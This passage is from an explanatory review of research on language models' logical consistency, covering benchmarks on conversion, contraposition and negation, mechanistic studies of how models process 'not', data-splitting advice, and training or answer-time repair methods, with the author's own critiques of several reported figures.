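| Conversion: "no fish are mammals" becomes "no mammals are fish" | 100% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 70.2% |
| Conversion: "all mammals are animals" becomes "some animals are mammals" | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Obversion: "all mammals are animals" becomes "no mammals are non-animals" | 99.3% | 99.0% | 88.7% | 53.0% |
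| Contraposition: "all mammals are animals" becomes "all non-animals are non-mammals" | 99.3% | 96.8% | 71.0% | 22.2% |
| Contraposition: "some animals are not mammals" becomes "some non-mammals are not non-animals" | 99.3% | 94.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made few mistakes on these rewrites, while the older models did much worse on contraposition than on a plain swap. Missing or misplaced negations accounted for 66–85% of the errors in contraposition and 73–87% in obversion, depending on the model. In conversion, the open models usually kept the wrong quantity word, as in "all animals are mammals".

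Some of the errors come from not knowing the terminology. When the prompt defined contraposition and gave an example, models of about 70 billion parameters improved by 74 percentage points, and the definition alone improved them by 48. Many of them could therefore negate and swap the classes once they knew what the word meant. GPT-4.1's score of 2% on converting "all" sentences also understates its ability, because its usual mistake in conversion was to reply that no valid conversion exists, which is correct for "all" sentences in modern logic.

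The answer key is inconsistent in one place. Gemini's only bad score was 10% on the contraposition of "no" sentences, where the key's correct answer is that no valid contraposition exists. But the benchmark's own rules produce one. Obversion turns "no fish are mammals" into "all fish are non-mammals". Converting that sentence, as the benchmark allows for "all" sentences elsewhere, gives "some non-mammals are fish", and a second obversion gives "some non-mammals are not non-fish". If Gemini wrote sentences like the last one, it was applying the traditional convention more consistently than the key.

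A probe set that uses "all" and "some" should therefore state the convention or add a premise such as "there are some fish". The cracks set avoids the problem because its sentences are about two named things.

### Sets of related questions

Other benchmarks combine rewrites with longer inferences. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 sets. In a typical contradiction, a model accepts an "if" sentence but rejects its contrapositive, or accepts every step in a chain of reasoning but rejects the conclusion. Of 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

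If GPT-4.1's errors were independent, its 83% accuracy would make it consistent on about 49% of sets, since the sets average 3.9 questions and 0.83 to the power 3.9 is about 0.49. The observed figure is 46.7%. With 493 sets, the margin of error is more than 4 points, so the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. This calculation assumes that a set counts as consistent only if every answer is right. If compatible wrong answers also counted, independent errors would give a figure higher than 49%, and GPT-4.1 would be less consistent than its accuracy predicts.

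The gaps for the other models, which reach 57 points, are harder to explain this way. If every question in a set of this size were equally hard and errors were independent, the gap could not exceed about 46 points at any accuracy. A larger gap means that the errors are spread more evenly across sets than they would be by chance. This would happen if most sets contained one question of a type the model usually gets wrong, such as a contrapositive. A model that missed exactly one question in every set of four would have an item accuracy of 75% and a set-level score of zero.

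*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests for contradictions more directly. Its benchmark, ECF-Bench, asks about an argument's premises and conclusion in separate queries. It counts a failure when a model affirms all the premises but denies the conclusion, because those answers cannot all be true, whatever the facts. The arguments come from 3,200 test suites, and the theorem prover Z3 certified the correct answers. Seven models failed between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the form of the argument and the number of steps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The results concern the length and structure of arguments, so they complement scores for each type of rewrite but do not replace them.

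*LogiConBench* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise consistency when it is given all the statements at once. A program starts from simple propositions and combines them with "and", "or" and "not" into a growing network, recording which statements imply or exclude each other. It then picks two to five statements, works out every possible combination of true and false for them, rewrites some of the formulas into equivalent ones and translates them into English.

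In the easier task, the model sees one combination and judges whether it leads to a contradiction. The best models usually got 85–95% of these right. In the harder task, the model has to list every possible combination. GPT-5 did best, but it produced a completely correct list only 34% of the time, even with worked examples. Most models scored below 1%.

The low scores on the harder task are partly due to mistakes in compiling the answer rather than inconsistency. With two statements, there are only four combinations to consider. GPT-5 judged single combinations correctly 93% of the time, so checking all four should have produced a correct list about 75% of the time (0.93⁴), but it produced one only 41% of the time. In the error analysis, models left combinations out, repeated some, or gave an intermediate step as the final answer.

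Some scores on the easier task also look too low to be a measure of logical ability. GPT-4o got 33% of the statement pairs right, when guessing would get 50%. It did badly on both consistent and inconsistent pairs, so always giving the same answer doesn't explain the low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 59% to 85% after it saw three examples, which suggests it had misunderstood the task or the required format.

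The finding on wording is more useful for a probe set. When GPT-4o rewrote the stilted template sentences in natural English, large models did almost as well as before, but small models did clearly worse. Replacing the statements with common-sense or false ones made little difference. So for large models, unfamiliar wording and content seem to cause less trouble than searching through cases.

Changing a model's configuration between related queries can also cause contradictions. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, four models contradicted themselves about twice as often when related queries ran under different configurations as when they ran under the same one. A tester who changes the configuration between two rewrites may therefore blame the rewrite for a contradiction that the configuration caused.

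### "Should" and "should not"

Negating a question can change the advice a model gives. In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models about 14 ethical scenarios, wording the same action as something people should or should not do. Open models endorsed the prohibited action 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. The second figure was 317% higher than with positive wording, which implies a rate of about 24% for the positive version. Commercial models changed less, by between 19% and 128%. The paper proposes the Negation Sensitivity Index to measure this weakness.

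Their companion paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), gives an example of the scoring. In 80% of cases, open models disagreed with the statement that people who need money should not rob a store, and the paper counted each disagreement as support for the robbery.

This is too strong for two reasons. First, "they should do it" and "they should not do it" can both be false, since an action can be permitted without being required. A model that rejects "they should not rob the store" implies only that the robbery is permitted. That is still a bad answer, but for a less extreme action, a model could reasonably reject both statements. Second, the replies may be ambiguous, like answers to negative questions. A model that responds "no" to "they should not rob the store" may mean "no, they should not".

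Responses to the positive wording somewhat support this second explanation. When the statement was that people should do X, the open models agreed 29% of the time, about as often as American commercial models (25%) and Chinese ones (31%). A model that approved of robbery would presumably agree with the positive wording too. The study is therefore strong evidence that negated wording changes the replies of open models, but much weaker evidence that they recommend what the user has ruled out. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model to choose between full statements, such as "they should rob the store", "they may rob the store" and "they must not rob the store".

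### Repeating an answer after "not"

Models still make mistakes on open-ended questions, which avoid the ambiguity of "yes" and "no". In one test from *What BERT is not* (2019), BERT correctly ranked "bird" above a false completion for "a robin is a ____", but it also ranked "bird" higher for "a robin is not a ____", where "bird" is false. It got every positive sentence in that test right and every negative sentence wrong. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim) reported a similar failure in large language models, which may give the same reply to a question and to its negation.

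Yoon and colleagues at Seoul National University found that models still make mistakes with negation in 2026. They asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model, and so contradicted itself, for example by answering "Madrid" to both questions.

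| Model | Repeated its answer under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less. In older findings summarised by Hasan and colleagues, however, larger models of the GPT-3 generation were no better than smaller ones at detecting negation, and sometimes worse, until they were trained on instructions.

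When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. They also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If they were using "Madrid" to work out what to avoid, greater confidence that it was the capital should have made it easier to exclude.

Each model also had favourite answers to negated questions. For example, it might answer "Paris" whenever it was asked for something that is not the capital of a given country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. When Gemma 3-12B's original answer was also its favourite, it repeated that answer under negation in 66% of cases, compared with 47% otherwise.

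In these questions, unlike in answer-preserving rewrites, the negation changes the right answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?" also has countless right answers, and it is such an odd question that someone who typed it outside a test might well have made a mistake. Some of the repeated answers may therefore come from the model treating the negation as an error. This explanation is weaker for the cracks set, where the model is given a whole sentence to complete. But "A does not find it ____" also calls for a different word from "A finds it ____", so a model that repeats its first answer fails in both tasks.

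### What happens inside the models

Yoon and colleagues then examined how negation affects a model's internal processing, mostly in Gemma 3-12B. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and neurons then adjust the result. The team compared the activity of these components on the same question with and without the negation, using cases where the model had successfully changed its answer.

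The "not" had little direct effect on the end of the question, where the model forms its answer. It acted mainly through other words, especially those that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". This indirect effect shifted the model's internal state at the end of the question in much the same direction, whatever the question was about. To test whether the shift affected the answer, the researchers subtracted the average shift as the model processed negated questions. In up to 48.6% of cases, the model returned to its original answer.

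The shift has three effects on later components:

- Some attention heads look less at "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid".
- Other heads look more at "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- Some neurons favour particular cities, such as Paris.

The third effect explains the favourites. The neurons promoted similar candidates within a category even when the original answers differed. So the model was lowering the original answer's score, raising a favourite's, and outputting whichever scored higher, rather than choosing an alternative by checking what it had to exclude.

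In the failures, the same process occurred but was too weak. Negation reduced one head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on the selected neurons in cases where the model had repeated its answer, it gave a different answer in about 41% of them. Removing what the selected heads retrieved from words like "Spain" changed the answer in only 5%. These results are better evidence than the attention figures alone, because the researchers changed one part of the process and observed the effect. But the model still repeated its answer in more than half of the cases when they combined the two interventions, so the identified components are only part of the cause.

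*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RICA's, also found that models respond to "not", but often too weakly. It tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "an animal that is an amphibian is a ____" and the same prompt with "not". The models ranked the correct one of two candidate answers higher in 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negative ones. Adding "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough to put the correct answer first.

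They traced part of the problem to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words that often occur with the negated word, such as "frog" when "amphibian" is negated. Preventing these heads from drawing on most of the earlier words raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on negative prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral 7B's from 45.2% to 65.9%. Other parts of the model had therefore already computed something closer to the right answer.

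The two studies describe the successful cases differently. In the Seoul study, the model suppresses one answer and promotes a favourite. In the amphibian study, it mainly builds a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes solids and liquids. It also suppresses gas, but to a lesser extent. The prompts may account for the difference. "Not an amphibian" names the thing to exclude, and a model can learn what usually contrasts with it, whereas with "not the capital of Spain" the model has to recall Madrid before it can avoid it.

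The cracks set is closer to the amphibian prompts, because "easier" and "harder" are a familiar pair and the model has only those two options. Neither study tested such comparisons. If the same weakness affects them, a model should fail most often on the negated variants of the axioms it is most confident about, because the negation must then reverse a stronger preference. A tester can check this by ranking the probe sets by the probability the model gives to the right word in the original sentence and seeing whether accuracy on the negated variants falls as that probability rises.

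## Training or repairing a model to answer consistently

Training on more probes may fix a model that contradicts itself on a probe set, but the model can also learn the answers to those probes without becoming any more consistent. Whether the tester can distinguish these outcomes depends heavily on which probes are held out of training.

### Splitting the data

All the variants of an axiom should go together in either the training data or the test data. If a tester instead shuffles all the sentences and puts 80% of them in the training data, the model will train on about 19 of the 24 cracks variants, which show how width and cracks go together, before it is tested on the other five. The premise swap and conclusion swap of each form also differ only in the names, so 16 of the 24 variants have a twin. Each twin has an 80% chance of being in the training data, so about half of the test sentences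 (16/24 × 0.8 = 53%) would repeat training sentences with the names exchanged.

Zhou and colleagues seem to have followed the rule. Their generated test set has about 1,000 statements from 170 axioms, nearly six per axiom, which is as many as the generator made for each. A random tenth of the 10,000 checked statements would have come from nearly 800 axioms. For the same reason, *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) splits its data by "case file", a set of premises with several questions about it.

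Splitting the training and test data by axiom is not always enough. One of RICA's search strategies paired school grades to infer, for example, that someone in first grade is younger than someone in third. Comparing first grade with fourth would count as a different axiom, but a model that has learned one hardly needs to infer the other. The split also has to match the claim. To show that a model has learned to handle antonyms in general, a tester needs to hold back some antonyms as well as some axioms.

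### What RICA's models learned from training

Zhou and colleagues trained their models on up to 8,000 checked statements, each repeated with five pairs of names to make 40,000. RoBERTa and ERNIE then reached almost 90% accuracy on new generated statements, but every model stayed near 50% on the human-written ones. In a separate run, the team varied RoBERTa-large's training data from zero to 80,000 examples. Its accuracy on generated statements levelled off near 80% after about 10,000 examples and stayed near 50% on human-written ones throughout. Training on 100,000 unchecked statements did not change accuracy on the human-written statements either.

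Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the generator's sentence patterns and no common sense. But the human-written set may simply be a harder test. It is mostly about materials and physical properties, while the generated axioms are mostly about people and animals. It also has antonyms and paraphrases, which the large generated set lacks, because the program that made it only added "not" and swapped the entities. (Three orders, each with and without "not", make six variants per axiom.)

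The human-written set is not too hard for people. They scored 91.7% on a sample of both sets. If the sample contained the two sets in proportion to their sizes, people got about 86% of the human-written statements right even if all their mistakes were on those statements.

A shortcut that Zhou and colleagues did not test for would also produce very similar results. All the generated comparative axioms they print as examples have a positive word, such as "more" or "better", in the original wording. If the rest do too, a model can choose the right word in nearly all the generated statements without understanding the axioms, by starting from the positive word and reversing it once for each "not" and once for each swap. On a human-written set of 24, this method gets 12 right because it ignores antonyms, which appear in half of the variants.

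A tester could separate these explanations by exchanging the axioms and the wording:

| | Generator's wording | Human wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generated axioms | up to about 90% | not tested |
| Human-written axioms | not tested | about 50% |

If accuracy drops when people reword the generated axioms, the wording is the cause. If it drops when the generator words the human-written axioms, the cause is the knowledge those axioms require. In that second case, a model using the shortcut would do well on axioms such as "A is more transparent than B" but get all six versions of the cracks axiom wrong, because that axiom's original word is "harder".

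### New logic in familiar words

In 2022, Sanyal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of logic. They used a program to generate both the training and the test data, so the vocabulary stayed the same and only the logic changed. Each example has facts, rules and a statement that the model has to label "True", "False" or "Unknown". The table shows F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is, for a RoBERTa-large model trained on rules with "and", "or" and "not". A perfect score is 1.

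| Test | RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|
| New examples like those in training | 1.00 | not tested |
| Rules replaced by their contrapositives | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast sets | 0.47 | 0.88 |

On contraposition, the model scored almost the same as the three computer science students it was compared with. The paper gives the model's contraposition score as 0.40 in its comparison with people, but as 0.79 in two other places. The choice of training data made little difference to RoBERTa-large, which scored between 0.78 and 0.80 on contraposition whether its training rules included "and", "or", both or neither.

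The contrast sets make small edits that can change the answer. Suppose that Charlie is tall, and that if Charlie is tall, Erin is kind. It follows that Erin is kind. If the rule instead requires Charlie to be tall and round, the answer becomes "Unknown", because we aren't told that Charlie is round. If it requires Charlie to be tall or round, Erin is still kind. A model with a perfect score on familiar examples was often wrong about such edits, so it can't have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean in general. Larger models did better, but T5-11B, with 11 billion parameters, scored only 0.61.

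One possible cause was that the models had learned to guess the label from incidental features, such as the number of rules. To test this, Sanyal and colleagues removed the "Unknown" examples and gave every set of facts and rules equal numbers of true and false statements, so that such features could not predict the label. RoBERTa-large then scored 0.83 on the contrast sets and 0.72 on contraposition. Both scores were still well below its near-perfect score on familiar data, so incidental features cannot be the whole explanation.

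The rise from 0.47 to 0.83 is harder to interpret, because removing "Unknown" also made the test easier. For the edits with "and", four of the seven versions of each example have the answer "Unknown". A model would get the remaining three right even if it overlooked the added condition.

### Training on several answers at once

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it ignores whether two answers fit together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this causes many failures, and that many existing remedies are all ways of optimising a model for consistency across related outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises LoCo-LMs, a method that trains models' beliefs to comply with given logical rules. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a sequence of actions carries out an instruction.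 Penalising different scores for paraphrases of the same instruction made the scores more stable and more accurate.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) first trained models to imitate consistent answers, which worked poorly. The models contradicted themselves so often that consistent examples were hard to collect, and the trained models did badly on new scenarios. The researchers then rewarded models when their judgment of a whole set of rules was consistent with the original model's answers about each rule separately. Such a reward can make a model agree with its earlier answers, but it doesn't measure whether those answers were right.

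Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, trained models to judge whether a relation still holds when its two names are swapped, as "sibling of" does and "part of" does not. RoBERTa-large started at about 50%, which is what guessing would give. The usual similarity between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so Yuan and Vlachos used a distance that depends on the order:

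d(p, h) = 1 − sim(h, p ∘ l)

Here p and h are the embeddings of the two sentences, l is a vector for a label such as "entailment", and p ∘ l is the first embedding modified by l. Training makes the distance small for the right label and large for the wrong one.

With the new method, the model reached 100% after 48 training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning needed 336 examples to reach 100% and did more damage to the model's existing abilities. It lowered performance on MNLI's general sentence pairs by 11.2%, compared with 5.8% for the new method.

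The perfect scores are weak evidence that the models understood direction. The data have 400,000 examples but only 14 relations, with one sentence template for each, and the paper describes no split by relation. A model could pass by memorizing the label for each of the 14 templates, and 48 examples would include each template about three times. Yuan and Vlachos consider the problem far from solved. A better test would be to train models on some relations, such as "mother of", and test them on others, such as "part of".

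### Making "not" count for more

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues proposed a method for models that answer "Madrid" even when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Adding "not" to a question often shifts a model's preferences too little, so they trained the model to make a larger shift when it was more confident in its original answer.

The method works with the scores, called logits, that a model gives to each possible next word. It takes the change that "not" already causes and multiplies it by a number β:

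target = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

It uses the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other word outscores the original answer by as much as the original answer used to outscore the runner-up. Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 without "not", and 8 and 7 with it, so the model still answers "Madrid". Madrid's original lead was 4, so Paris now needs a lead of 4, which requires a β of about 2.7 and gives target scores of about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. The model is trained towards these targets, while another term in the objective keeps its answers to ordinary questions the same.

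Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on questions from one benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, the model then changed its answer 96.6% of the time when a question was negated, up from 58.1% before training. The table gives the results on five other benchmarks and those of three standard methods. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer of each type, and general ability is the average score on four unrelated tests.

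| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type | Variety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.04 |
| Larger shifts for confident answers | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.68 |
| Imitate a substitute answer | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 76.98 |
| Make the original answer less likely | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 77.95 |
| Prefer a substitute to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.36 |

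The new method reduced general ability by 0.36 points, and the largest drop on any of the four tests was 0.69 points, in school mathematics. Making the original answer less likely reduced general ability even less, but nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong type, such as something other than a city where a city was needed. Imitation made the model rely on a few common answers. When the original answer was one of these, imitation made the model less likely to change it than before (18.8%, down from 34.2%).

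Yoon and colleagues also split the new method's results into questions whose original answer was the favourite (40.2% changed) and all other questions (67.1%). No average of those two numbers can reach 85%, let alone 96.6%. Either the breakdown covers different questions or some of the figures are wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The test also counts any change of answer after a single negation as correct. A model that has learned to change its answer whenever the input contains "not" would fail on double reversals, as DeBERTa did after training on single negations, so anyone who uses the method should also test the model on double reversals.

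### Repairs made while answering

A program can also correct a model's answers without changing the model. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example, BeliefBank (2021), which stored a model's answers and used a solver to flip the ones that clashed most with the rest. BeliefBank needed people to supply the logical links between answers, while ConCoRD (2022) used an entailment model to find them.

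*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* similarly uses an entailment model to find and repair contradictions between a model's answers. Across 17 models, this raised the share of consistent question sets by 6.6 percentage points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. The accuracy of single answers rose by 2.8 points, which alone could account for most of the average gain in consistency. If errors are independent and a set counts only when every answer is right, a 2.8-point rise in accuracy raises the set-level score by about 7 points from a starting accuracy of 83%, and by about 5 points from 75%.

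Salla and colleagues use a logic solver, which can prove that a group of statements conflicts. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and translates its answer into a logical formula.
2. The solver checks whether this formula, the premises and the earlier answers can all be true together.
3. If they can't, the solver picks out a group of answers that conflict, and the model uses this to revise its answer or withdraw an earlier one.
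4. If two attempts fail, the answer becomes "Unknown".

With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The whole process took about 1.5 times as long as answering directly. Taking a majority vote over 20 answers to each question took 2.75 times as long and raised the share of sets without a contradiction to only 63%, because it handles each question separately.

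The weak point is the translation, which was correct about 93% of the time. The solver also works only from what the formulas contain, so for the cracks set, someone would have to add a rule linking "harder" to "easier". Without it, the solver would not detect the conflict between "A finds it harder than B" and "A finds it easier than B".

A model that always answered "Unknown" would never contradict itself, because that answer makes no claim. Salla and colleagues report that the repaired models did not use "Unknown" more often, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. A simpler version of the method, which changes every conflicting answer to "Unknown", raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 62% to 92% in one experiment. With about five questions per set, at least 6% of all answers must have become "Unknown", but the reported share of "Unknown" answers rose by only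 one percentage point.

For stated probabilities, Imel and Qi tried a repair that needs no solver. They asked for the probability of a claim (q₀) and of its opposite (q₁), and averaged the first with the complement of the second:

R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2

If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its opposite, R is 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its opposite. The repaired pair always adds up to 1, but the model must be asked twice. For any single pair, the repair reduces the Brier score averaged over the two wordings (lower is better) by δ²/4, where δ is the complement discrepancy. The reduction is 0.01 in this example.

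The repaired answer can still be worse than the better of the two originals. Imel and Qi applied the repair in every round of their simulated discussions and measured the Brier scores after five rounds.

| Model | Original wording | Opposite wording | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

Only for Gemma were the repaired answers better than the answers from its better wording. For Qwen and Llama, the repair mixed good answers with bad ones. Repair is still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which wording will work better. Reminding the models that the two probabilities must add up to 1 was less reliable, since it improved the average score for Qwen and Llama but made Gemma's worse.

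### Agreement without understanding

A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly consistent but uninformative, and its Brier score is 0.25 on every claim, true or false.

A repair can turn a biased model into one like this. Suppose a model gives "easier" a probability of 0.9 in every cracks probe, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In the original order, this means a 90% chance that the cracks are easier for A. After the conclusion swap, it means a 90% chance that they are easier for B, and so a 10% chance that they are easier for A. Averaging the two chances for A gives 0.5, which removes the contradiction. But neither answer was based on the premise, so averaging them can't produce an inference about wide things and cracks.

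If the model instead applies the axiom backwards in every variant, its answers already agree, and a repair that corrects only contradictions will leave them all wrong. Reports of a repair should therefore include accuracy as well as consistency, as Salla and colleagues do, and show how often the repaired model answers "Unknown" or gives a probability near 0.5.
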